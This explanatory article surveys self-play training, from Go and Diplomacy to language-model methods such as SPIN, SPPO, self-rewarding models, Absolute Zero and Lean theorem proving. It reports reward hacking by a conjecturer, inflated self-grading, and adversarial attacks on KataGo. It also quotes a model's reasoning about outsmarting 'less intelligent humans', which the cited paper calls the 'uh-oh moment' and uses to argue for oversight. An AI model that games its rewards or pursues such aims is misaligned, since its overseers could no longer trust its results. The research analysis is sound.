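Another program began with networks trained on human games but had nothing to anchor it to human play during self-play, and its moves became less and less human-like. It scored 15% in games among a mixed group of programs, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

The 2022 paper calls language the clearest example of the problem. Programs that invent their own way to communicate in a cooperative game will almost certainly not arrive at English. Agents that already know English can also drift away from it, as happened in 2017 when Lewis and colleagues trained agents to negotiate with each other. An agent rewarded only for good deals has no reason to keep its messages readable to people, as long as its partner understands them.

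Copying human experts limits a Go program, because a better move wins whether or not anyone has played it before. In Diplomacy, though, knowing human habits is part of playing well, because how good a move is depends partly on what the other players expect.

### Strong on average but not in every case

Even in two-player zero-sum games, the guarantee holds only for the exact equilibrium, and training a large network only approximates it. Bakhtin and colleagues tested how much this matters by stopping the two-player version of DORA from learning and training another program solely to beat it. DORA had beaten top human players by a wide margin, but the new program won 90.5% of its games against DORA. In a game with hidden choices, exploiting a fixed player is much easier than learning a strategy that nobody can exploit.

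Go programs have the same kind of weakness, although both players can see the whole board. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks on KataGo, a leading open-source program that learned by self-play. The researchers trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, using far less computing power than KataGo's training had used. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength.

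The attacker beat KataGo by leading it to build a ring of stones around some of the attacker's own. The attacker then surrounded the ring and captured it because KataGo didn't detect the danger in time. More search didn't reliably help, since the attacker could still win when KataGo examined up to ten million continuations per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

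A likely reason is that self-play gives a program practice mainly in the positions its own copies create. If neither copy tends to build such rings, the network rarely loses games by misjudging them. The game result is an exact reward, but the network's estimate of its chance of winning is learned, and like a reward model it can be badly wrong in unfamiliar positions.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the defended version from December 2023. The developers added positions from newer attacks in February 2024, but another attacker, which used a larger and longer ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, which examined 65,536 continuations per move. The researchers say that people could easily deal with the ring shapes in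 these attacks. Training on known attacks did make KataGo harder to beat, since the original attacks had won more often against undefended versions, but it did not teach KataGo how to handle such attacks in general.

A program with these weaknesses can beat every human champion in normal play and still lose to an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Its average results against people are therefore poor evidence of how it will perform against an opponent searching for its mistakes.

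### What language tasks would have to supply

AlphaGo Zero's loop depended on several features of Go that most language tasks lack. One is exact rules, which let the program compute the position that would follow any move it tried in its search. DeepMind still had to choose the scoring system carefully, because the usual human methods don't give a well-defined score if a game stops before the territory boundaries are settled. In training, the program used a version that can score any final position. Proof checkers and programming languages offer similar precision, but in a conversation no rule determines how a person will reply to advice.

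Self-play starts out poor and needs an enormous amount of practice, so it matters that each attempt takes little time and compute. A game of Go or Stratego can run entirely inside a computer. A language model can also write practice problems and attempt them without human help, although long answers and slow tests take far more time and compute than moves on a board. If the task involves people, developers can replace them with simulated users, but the model then learns from any mistakes in the simulation. It may learn to satisfy a simulated customer in ways that would annoy a real one.

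Each game also has to produce a decisive result. The rules of Go determine the winner, regardless of how elegant the moves looked. In mathematics and programming, a verifier can often provide a similar result, although its checks may be incomplete. Turning an open-ended task into a contest, as in proposals to have two models debate, supplies an opponent, but a judge still has to decide who won.

Finally, the opponent has to be about as strong as the learner. A beginner who loses every game to a champion learns little about which moves were better. A copy of the program solves this problem automatically, since it improves at the same pace and either side may win. In most language-model self-play, the proposer has to set problems of suitable difficulty, which is harder than copying a Go program. A model that gets better at solving problems doesn't necessarily get better at setting them, and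 its problems may be trivial, impossible or badly worded.

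## Do self-play alignment methods leave human preference behind?

Researchers have proposed several ways to train chatbots by self-play, so that people no longer have to rank each new batch of answers. Most of these methods have no equivalent of the rules of Go to decide who wins. One can find what such a method aims at by working out where it would settle if training went perfectly. In each case below, that endpoint depends on what people wrote, what they chose, or what a model learned from both.

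### Telling its own answers from people's

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced a method called SPIN for models that have already learned to imitate a set of human-written answers. For each prompt, the data contain a reference answer y, and the current model writes its own answer y′. A new copy of the model then trains to make y more likely relative to y′, by minimising

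loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

m = λ × [ log( P_new(y) / P_old(y) ) − log( P_new(y′) / P_old(y′) ) ]

At the start the two copies are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the reference answer and halves that of the model's own answer, then with λ = 1 the loss falls to about 0.22. The new copy then generates the answers for the next round. The formula is nearly the same as that of direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known direct alignment algorithm, except that the reference answer always counts as the winner, so nobody has to compare answers.

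If the model's answers have exactly the same distribution as the reference answers, y and y′ are random draws from one source, so m averages zero whatever the new copy does. The loss is a convex function of m, so its average can't fall below its value at m = 0, and the new copy can do no better than stay the same. Chen and colleagues prove this, and also that with a suitable λ, training stops only when the two distributions match.

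They also derive the ideal result of each round:

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × ( P_reference(y) / P_old(y) )^(1/λ)

Suppose people admit uncertainty in 40% of their answers to a question and the model does so in 10%. With λ = 2, the model's share rises to 21%, 30% and 35% over three rounds and then slowly approaches 40%. The same formula makes an answer rarer if it is more common in the model's output than in the reference data, even if it is better than anything in the data. The Go network that learned to predict experts' moves had the same limit.

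In the experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 prompts for four rounds. Its average score on six standard tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16, while simply training it further to imitate the same data added less than a point. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two about one point together. Chen and colleagues write that a fixed human target "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the model, but their model was learning to match another chatbot. Its reference answers came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's Turbo models.

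A 2026 analysis places SPIN in an older family of methods. In adversarial imitation learning, which researchers have used to train robots, one player chooses a scoring rule r that separates an expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the other chooses a policy that closes the gap:

max over r, min over policy: average r(expert) − average r(policy) − penalty(r)

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that SPIN plays this game with a single network, computing the score from the ratio P_new / P_old. The game amounts to minimising a distance between the policy and the expert. Standard SPIN minimises the KL divergence, and other penalties give other distances. All of these distances are zero when the policy reproduces the expert exactly, so changing the distance affects how training proceeds but still trains the policy to match the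 expert.

The choice still matters in practice. SPIN puts no limit on the scores, and in one run the size of its training updates fell from near 10,000 to about 0.0001. Li and colleagues' version, which keeps the scores within a fixed range, raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 51.6% to 57.1% on a set of science questions after three rounds, compared with 55.1% for SPIN and 54.5% for ordinary imitation. The gain was only 1.5 points with a 14-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues also point out that some reference answers are no better than the model's own, which makes the training signal misleading. This should happen more often as models improve.

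The convergence proof assumes that the model can represent the expert exactly. It applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, but developers use the policy from the last round. The same framework includes methods that replace the expert's answers with those a judge prefers.

### A game scored by preferences

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turn preference itself into a game. Let P(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer y to answer y′. Two policies each write an answer, and each policy's payoff is its chance of being preferred. The method looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

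best policy = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

The two payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, and von Neumann's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. An equilibrium policy wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

The equilibrium can differ sharply from the result of ordinary RLHF when preferences form a cycle. Suppose people choose between three answers as follows:

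| | against A | against B | against C | average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B | 10% | – | 60% | 35% |
| C | 60% | 40% | – | 50% |

A has the highest average win rate, so a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives it the highest score. The model has to place all three answers on one scale, so it predicts that people will choose A over C about 60% of the time, but they actually choose C 60% of the time. Without a KL penalty, a policy trained on those scores would always answer A, and a rival that always answered C would beat it.

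The equilibrium plays A, B and C with probabilities 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Against A, this mixture wins 1/6 × 50% + 1/6 × 10% + 2/3 × 60% = 50% of the time. The same calculation gives 50% against B and against C, so no rival can beat the mixture more than half the time. C gets the most weight because it beats A and loses only narrowly to B. RLHF and the equilibrium give different results, but both calculations use only the percentages in the table, which record what people chose.

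Group preferences can form a cycle even when each person's are consistent. If one person ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium policy serves such a divided public better than the reward-model policy does. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size each strongly prefer one answer. The reward-model policy gives everyone the same answer, and it switches completely to another when one group grows from just under a third of the population to just over. The equilibrium policy gives each answer about a third of the time and shifts only slightly.

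This is an advantage over RLHF, but only in how to combine people's preferences. In practice, a trained preference model stands in for the random person. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model that compares two answers, then refining it on human choices.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, made the game practical for chatbots with a method called SPPO. In each round the policy writes several answers to a prompt, a preference model estimates how often each would beat the policy's other answers, and training aims for

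log( P_new(y) / P_old(y) ) = η × ( win rate of y − 1/2 )

Suppose the three answers above each start with probability 1/3 and η is 10. If an answer ties with a copy of itself, A wins 60% of the time, C 50% and B 40%. After one round, the probabilities are about 67% for A, 24% for C and 9% for B. C beats A, which is now common, so C has the highest win rate, at 56%, and gains most in the next round. With small enough steps, the average of the policies over many rounds approaches the equilibrium.

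Wu and colleagues trained their models on about 60,000 prompts and no human-written answers. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate rose from 22.9% to 38.8% over three rounds of training. Wu and colleagues stress that this training needed no supervision from GPT-4 or other stronger models. But PairRM, a small preference model, judged the answers during training, and according to *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), it had already learned from a large set of human and GPT-4 data.

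Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, found that PairRM, the judge SPPO relies on, often gives one answer a near-certain chance of beating another that means the same thing. SPPO then trains the policy to match these probabilities. Under SPPO, Llama-3-8B's AlpacaEval score rose, but its score on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, fell from 31.0 to 29.8. S-SPPO moves each probability closer to 50% as the answers become more alike. If PairRM gives one answer a 95% chance of winning and the similarity is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the training target becomes 54.5%. S-SPPO also keeps the model's internal representations of the two answers apart. With both changes, the Arena-Hard score rose from 30.0 to 31.5. Differences of this size are close to the noise in the benchmark, but S-SPPO also ended ahead of SPPO on AlpacaEval, with 41.0%. It still uses PairRM as the judge, but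 gives PairRM's preferences less weight when the answers are similar.

### A model that grades itself

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback, and that a reward model fitted once to human choices can't improve along with the policy. They therefore use a single model to write the answers and grade them, instead of a separate judge.

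The model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, first learned from 3,200 human-written examples of good answers. It also learned to grade answers from 1,630 example evaluations. An earlier version of the model had written these, and the team kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings. In each round of self-training, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them out of five for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair for DPO.

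| | First model, human-based data only | After one round of self-training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model became a better judge as it trained on its own verdicts, but it improved more from the grading examples selected using human rankings. Those examples raised its agreement with people by 13.6 points, from 65.1%, and two rounds of self-training added three more. Because success was measured by agreement with people, the experiment couldn't have shown the model becoming a better judge than they are. The answers more than doubled in length, which may explain part of the higher win rate, since judges tend to favour long answers. In a small blind comparison, the researchers also preferred the later models.

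The outcome of such a loop is clearest in a simplified version. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a model whose reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer. If a model gives three answers with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%, and the penalty for moving away from the current policy has strength 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. The leading answer goes from 50% to 66% and then to 87%. This training makes the model more accurate if its leading answer was right, but otherwise makes it repeat the same mistake more often. A model that grades answers against written criteria can do better, because it may recognise a good answer that it rarely writes, but its standard for a good answer still comes from human text and earlier tuning.

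Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off, and later experiments support this. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* ran four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama-3-8B, with a correction for length, and the win rates after each round were 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found one reason. As the model improves, its worst answers improve too and become more like its best. The quality gap between the two, as graded by another model, shrank to a ninth of its original size. DPO trains a model on the difference between the answers in a pair, so the model learns almost nothing from very similar answers. Wang and colleagues preserved the gap by taking rejected answers from the original model and preferred ones from a briefly trained successor. With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the win rate from 19.7% to 29.4%.

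Another remedy is to train the judge as well. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the model also compares pairs of its own evaluations and learns from the ones it considers more accurate. This brought the win rate to 39.4% after four rounds, but the judge soon favored high scores more strongly. The model picked the evaluation that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and almost 98% in the second. The average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement didn't last.

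Self-rewarding has also done little to improve models' mathematics. Yuan and colleagues saw smaller gains there than in writing or the humanities, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes existing methods as performing poorly in mathematics.

### Removing the prompts but keeping the judge

The methods so far take their prompts from people or from another model. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has the model write its own prompts. One copy of Llama-3.2-3B acts as both proposer and solver. The solver receives a reward for each answer, and the proposer receives more when the solver's average reward is low, which pushes it towards harder prompts. After 500 steps, it generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for instructions for a submarine that could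 dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank.

"Data-free" refers only to the prompts. Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model trained on preference data, scored the answers. Using such a model also makes difficulty hard to measure, because its scores are meaningful only for comparing answers to the same prompt. A proposer that searches for low scores may find hard prompts, or just prompts that the reward model happens to score low.

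The game did degenerate in some runs. With a different reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even those unrelated to programming. Kuba and colleagues countered this by adding a second score, for which the original model graded each exchange on seven criteria. One criterion was whether the user would probably like the response's form and style, so the correction was another estimate of human preference.

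Ordinary reinforcement learning on a standard set of prompts produced a model that beat the original in 40.9% of comparisons. Ties were counted separately, and the original would win a third of comparisons with itself. Self-play from the same starting point reached 40.6%, so the model's own prompts were about as useful as the standard ones. Adding self-play after the ordinary training raised the win rate to 43.1%. Most of the benefit was in open-ended conversation, and results on some typical chatbot requests got worse.

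### How far beyond human preference?

SPIN trains a model to match what people wrote rather than what they prefer, which usually limits the model more. The model can outperform people, or be right where they can't judge, only to the extent that the reference answers already do. If the references were proofs that a program had checked, for example, the model could learn from mathematics that no rater could assess, but that knowledge would come from outside the self-play.

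Nash learning and SPPO can produce a model that outperforms people, for the same reason RLHF can. But if raters usually prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain correct one, the equilibrium between those two answers is to always give the wrong one, just as in RLHF. The game only ensures that people wouldn't prefer another policy overall, so it doesn't prevent mistakes that people like.

It is harder to say whether self-rewarding models leave human preference behind. A model trained on far more text than any rater has read might detect errors the rater would miss, so training on its own judgments could make it right more often on questions people can't judge. Its judgments can also move away from human ones, as the inflated grades in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* did, without becoming more accurate. Nothing in the training loop can distinguish improvement from drift without improvement,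 and neither can the published tests, which mostly measure approval by people or other language models.

Kuba and colleagues say that, without verifiable rewards, the upper bound on their method's performance is related to the quality of the reward model's judgement. They say the method should work at least as well with verifiable rewards, and a later version of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* also reports improvements on mathematics and coding benchmarks. A program that checks answers could replace the reward model without changing the proposer or solver, and the solver would then be trained to give correct answers rather than preferred ones.

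## How does self-play work when a program checks the answers?

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a Python interpreter as the verifier. One language model writes programming puzzles and then tries to solve them, and Python computes the right answers, so nobody supplies a set of problems or an answer key.

### Puzzles that a computer can mark

Each puzzle hides a program, its input or its output from the solver. For example, a program that adds up the squares of the numbers in a list returns 14 for the list [1, 2, 3]. The solver may get the program and the list and have to predict the output. It may get the program and the output and have to find a list that produces 14, so [3, 2, 1] would also be correct. Or it may get several lists with their results and a short description, and have to write the program. Python then tests the solver's program on lists that the solver was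 not given.

When a puzzle hides the output or the input, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input to get the output. When a puzzle hides the program, the proposer takes a program from an earlier puzzle and writes new inputs and a description. Python always produces the answer key, so the key is right even if the model couldn't solve the puzzle itself. The self-rewarding models in the previous section had no such protection against their own mistakes.

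A puzzle enters training only if its program runs without an error, returns something, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output twice. These checks form a data gate, a filter that decides which self-generated tasks may be used for training. The gate is loose enough to pass a function that returns its input unchanged, which was the only example Zhao and colleagues supplied to start the loop. After that, the proposer's prompt usually contains a few earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different.

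### How hard should a puzzle be?

Reinforcement learning trains both roles. The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of attempts on which the solver succeeds:

proposer's reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

When the solver attempts a puzzle eight times, the puzzle earns 0 if the solver never succeeds or always succeeds, and 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 if it succeeds twice. The highest reward, 0.875, goes to a puzzle solved only once, although Zhao and colleagues describe this scheme as favouring moderate difficulty.

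Luck softens this preference for very hard puzzles. If the solver's true chance of success is 5%, all eight attempts fail about 66% of the time and the proposer gets nothing. For a true chance p, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

which peaks at p ≈ 26%. With 16 attempts the peak moves down to about 17%, so measuring difficulty more precisely pushes the proposer towards harder puzzles.

*CompassPlay* (2026) describes 1 − s as a common difficulty reward and proposes instead rewarding the proposer for where its tasks move the solver. *More* (October 2026) still uses 1 − s. Another choice, 1 − |2s − 1|, comes from *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), a system for long tasks in software environments.

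| Successes out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| *Explorer-Zero* | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Developers can also filter training data by difficulty. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which trains a model on optimisation problems, keeps any task that the solver gets right on one to seven of eight attempts.

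All these rules measure whether a task is hard for the current solver, not whether practising it will help. In *Absolute Zero*, the proposer's reward also mattered less than one might expect. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and gave the proposer no reward, the average score fell by just 1.4 points.

### What Absolute Zero achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three programming and six mathematics benchmarks, and averaged the scores for the two subjects. The main experiments used 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba.

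| Starting model | Training problems | Code | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Self-generated | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-generated | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 human-curated maths problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

The self-play model scored 50.4 overall, against 48.6 for the best model trained on human-curated problems. But it started from the version of Qwen that specialises in code. When both methods started from the same general-purpose model, self-play scored 1.8 points lower. In mathematics alone, the best model trained on curated data scored 45.8, well above either self-play model. So self-generated puzzles didn't clearly beat a good human problem set, but they came close, which is impressive for a method that needs no such set.

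More surprisingly, the puzzles raised the coding model's maths score by 15.2 points, even though they were all about code. Training on human-curated coding problems had raised maths scores by only 0.65 points on average. Larger models also gained more, with overall scores rising 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, gained 3.2 points.

The Llama model also produced some worrying text while it reasoned, in one case writing that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need oversight. A few examples can't show that self-play caused the text, but they illustrate a gap in the reward, since Python checks only the final answer, not the reasoning.

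### Replacing Python with a vote

Many questions, such as maths problems written in ordinary English, have a definite answer that no program can compute from the text. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote instead. Its proposer, called the challenger, and its solver start as copies of one model. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. If five of eight attempts give 12 and three give 15, training rewards 12.

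This is an intrinsic reward, computed from the model's own outputs. Like the simplest self-rewarding loop, it reinforces the model's most common answer whether or not that answer is right. The vote also affects which questions enter training, because R-Zero keeps only those whose success rate falls within a fixed range. A 5–3 split could mean the question is usefully difficult, or only that its wording is ambiguous.

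R-Zero nevertheless improved its models. Huang and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.81 points in general reasoning after three rounds. These benchmarks have independent answer keys, so the gains in accuracy are real.

### Learning to reason from simple games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the kind of self-play that worked for Go. A language model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker), and a simple negotiation game. At each turn it writes out its reasoning and then a move. The rules decide the result, and the winner gets +1 and the loser −1.

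One role in a game can have an advantage regardless of the player's skill, such as moving first. The team therefore subtracts the average result for that role in that game from each result. If the first player averages +0.3, a win counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out any reasoning after about 200 training steps.

The researchers then tested whether the games had improved reasoning in general. After 400 training steps on eight H100 graphics processors, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 34.0 to 44.5 across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which involved the games. Imitating 25,000 games played by a much larger model raised the average only to 39.7. The model may have carried over habits such as working through cases and calculating expected values, which appeared in its written reasoning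 for both the games and the maths problems.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained only two points. A model can also master games this small. Once it plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, every game against itself ends in a draw, so it has nothing more to learn from playing.

### Proving theorems in Lean

Mathematics doesn't run out of new problems, and proof checkers can mark the answers. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its compiler checks the proofs. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Lean in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* to study what happens when self-play runs for much longer than in earlier work.

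They began with 3,323 target theorems, ranging from school problems to undergraduate mathematics, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs. Copies of the model take three roles. For each target that remains unproved, a conjecturer (the proposer) writes a related but simpler theorem. The solver attempts every target and every new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs. A guide scores how useful and how clearly stated each new theorem is. The conjecturer's reward is

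difficulty × guide score

Difficulty is 1 − s, as in *Absolute Zero*, but falls to zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The guide rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4 and redundancy of the assumptions as 0 or 1. Its score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

A theorem that the solver proves on two of eight attempts has a difficulty of 0.75. If its relevance is 4, its complexity 1 and its redundancy 0, the guide score is 6 and the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. The team then rescales rewards within the batch. If the complexity is 3 or 4, the guide score is zero, whatever the difficulty.

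The guide is a judge whose rubric reflects human taste. Bailey and colleagues wrote the rubric by reading the conjecturer's output during a long trial run and adding penalties for the flaws they saw. But the guide affects only what the solver practises on, so a bad one can waste computing power, and Lean still checks whether each proof is correct.

After 200 rounds and 6.3 million generated outputs, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts at each. The comparison favors the small model, which had by then made about 1,600 attempts at every target and trained on its successes. But the extra attempts don't explain the whole result, because repeated sampling from the original small model did worse.

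A fairer comparison is with reinforcement learning on the targets alone. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's progress and estimated that self-play would eventually level off at a 7% higher share of targets proved. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to prove 1,346 of the theorems in 4 million outputs, and self-play proved almost 10% of these in 8 million. Part of that gain may be luck, because these theorems were selected for going unproved in one run of ordinary reinforcement learning, and a second run would probably have proved some of them.

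The team also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

- When the conjecturer didn't see the unproved targets and had no guide, it wrote plenty of theorems of suitable difficulty, but self-play did no better than reinforcement learning on the targets alone.
- When it saw the targets but had no guide, more than 80% of its theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The estimated final share of targets proved fell from 67.1% to 65.5%. That is a small loss, given that such estimates varied by about 1.1 points.
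- When the conjecturer stopped learning, the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it wrote. This version still beat ordinary reinforcement learning.

The long "or" statements are reward hacking by the conjecturer. They can be hard to prove, because the solver has to find a part it can prove, even when they don't help it reach the target. One popular algorithm for training the solver also made its attempts so alike that it nearly always proved a theorem in all eight attempts or in none, which left the conjecturer with almost no reward to learn from.

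### When can the set of proved theorems keep growing?

In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) worked out conditions under which a prover and a conjecturer can keep expanding their set of known theorems. Chen and Li treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if any prover of the relevant type would have a similar chance of proving either.

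One of their examples concerns powers of a number. In a small version, one theorem states that some power of 2 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. The exponent 5 proves it, since 2^5 = 32. A related theorem makes the same claim for a remainder of 18, and a prover that knows the first exponent only needs to add one, since 2^6 = 64.

The loop starts from theorems with known proofs. In each round the prover trains on its current collection, and the conjecturer moves from each theorem to a random neighbour. Chen and Li assume that if the prover succeeds on a theorem at least half the time, each attempt at a neighbour has at least a one-in-four chance of success. Eight attempts will then find a proof about 90% of the time. The new theorems and their proofs become the next training set.

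Whether the collection keeps growing depends on the shape of the network. Chen and Li require that, for any finite set of theorems, at least a fraction 1/κ of the link ends in the set belong to links that lead outside it. If each theorem has four neighbours and the network branches like an endless tree, κ is 2. If the theorems form an endless line, a block of any length has only two links out, so no fixed κ works for every block. The powers of 2 form a ring, so they fail the condition even though their neighbours are easy to find.

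Let ε be the share of training theorems that the prover fails to learn in a round. For an infinite network that meets the condition, Chen and Li prove that after t rounds the number of theorems the prover knows is, with high probability, at least

constant × ( (1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)) )^(2t)

With κ = 2 and ε = 0.05, the ratio is 0.95/0.875. Its square is about 1.18, so the guaranteed number grows by 18% per round and about fivefold in ten rounds. At the same κ, the guarantee disappears once ε reaches 0.125. The procedure can also be wasteful, since up to 5% of the chains of theorems may break off in each round. In the worst case, only about one in 170 would survive a hundred rounds.

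The proof assumes that the conjecturer can always find true neighbours and that training works equally well on every new collection, neither of which is certain for a real language model. Chen and Li also point out that a collection can keep growing by adding only longer and longer sums. They therefore propose measuring a prover by counting every theorem within a few links of one it knows. By this measure, a prover that knows six theorems from separate areas can score much higher than one that knows six variations on a single idea. A conjecturer whose statements span separate areas should be less likely to fill the collection with padded ones like those Bailey and colleagues saw.

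### Long tasks in software environments

A proof checker can mark any theorem a conjecturer writes, but an instruction such as "add these four songs to a new playlist" comes with no check, and it may be impossible because the songs may not exist. *Explorer-Zero* solves both problems by having the proposer carry out the task first. The proposer explores the environment, states a task, completes it, and saves the resulting state. The solver then starts from the original state and is given only the written task. It succeeds if it makes the same relevant changes as the proposer.

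The proposer also saves checkpoints. A solver that fails the whole task but reaches one of three checkpoints earns a third of the reward. This partial reward helps because all attempts at a long task often fail. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all 16 fail about 85% of the time, and the solver would learn nothing from them if only complete success were rewarded.

Liu, Belli and colleagues trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on eight H100 processors, for roughly 15 to 29 hours per run. AppWorld simulates apps for things like music and payments, ALFWorld is a household described in text, and ScienceWorld is a text-based laboratory. The table shows the share of tasks completed by the larger model on AppWorld and by the smaller one on the other two.

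| Training | AppWorld | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 17.1% | 7.0% |
| *Explorer-Zero* | 59.7% | 85.1% | 42.9% |
| Human-written tasks | 62.7% | 95.7% | 49.6% |
| *Explorer-Zero*, then human-written tasks | 69.2% | 98.6% | 63.3% |

On AppWorld, self-play did almost as well as training on human-written tasks, but it was further behind elsewhere. Combining the two worked best, although the models trained on both also trained for longer.

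The experiments include a version of R-Zero that uses the most common final state among the solver's attempts as the answer key. Without checkpoints, using saved states as the answer key did no better than this vote on AppWorld (45.8% against 47.3%) or ScienceWorld (24.7% against 24.8%). It did much better on ALFWorld, though on a different set of test tasks. A grounded reward alone therefore did not always beat the vote, and much of *Explorer-Zero*'s advantage came with the checkpoints.

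The saved state is also a stricter standard than the written task. If the proposer chose a detail but left it out of the instructions, a solver could follow them perfectly and still fail. Liu, Belli and colleagues note that a match shows only that the solver completed the task, not that the task was safe or appropriate.

### Starting from random parameters

All the systems described so far began with a model that had already learned from human text, so "zero data" meant no human-made training problems. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) also removed the human text. They started two small networks from random parameters. One network, the generator, writes programs in a very simple language where every string of instructions runs. The other, the learner, tries to predict each program's output one byte at a time.

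A difficulty reward fails here, because a program can make its output as hard to predict as it likes by inserting random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward the generator for sequences that would push the learner further along the path it has recently taken. Leaving out an adjustment for the size of each parameter's training steps, the reward is

| gradient on the new sequence · recent change in the learner's parameters |

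The gradient shows how the learner's parameters would have to change to predict the sequence better. "Recent" means the second half of training so far. For a learner whose two parameters have recently moved by (2, 0), a sequence with gradient (0.5, 0.1) scores 1.0. Random bytes might have a larger gradient, (0.1, 2), but score only 0.2 because it points in an unrelated direction. A sequence the learner has already mastered has a gradient near zero and scores almost nothing.

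By round 512 the generator had found a program for the Fibonacci sequence. Random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds to find one. The learner got steadily better at predicting real text, images, speech and music, although it had trained on none of them. Its error fell smoothly as computing power increased, and much faster than when the programs came from a fixed random source. After seeing enough examples in its input, it could also reverse a string or add two numbers.

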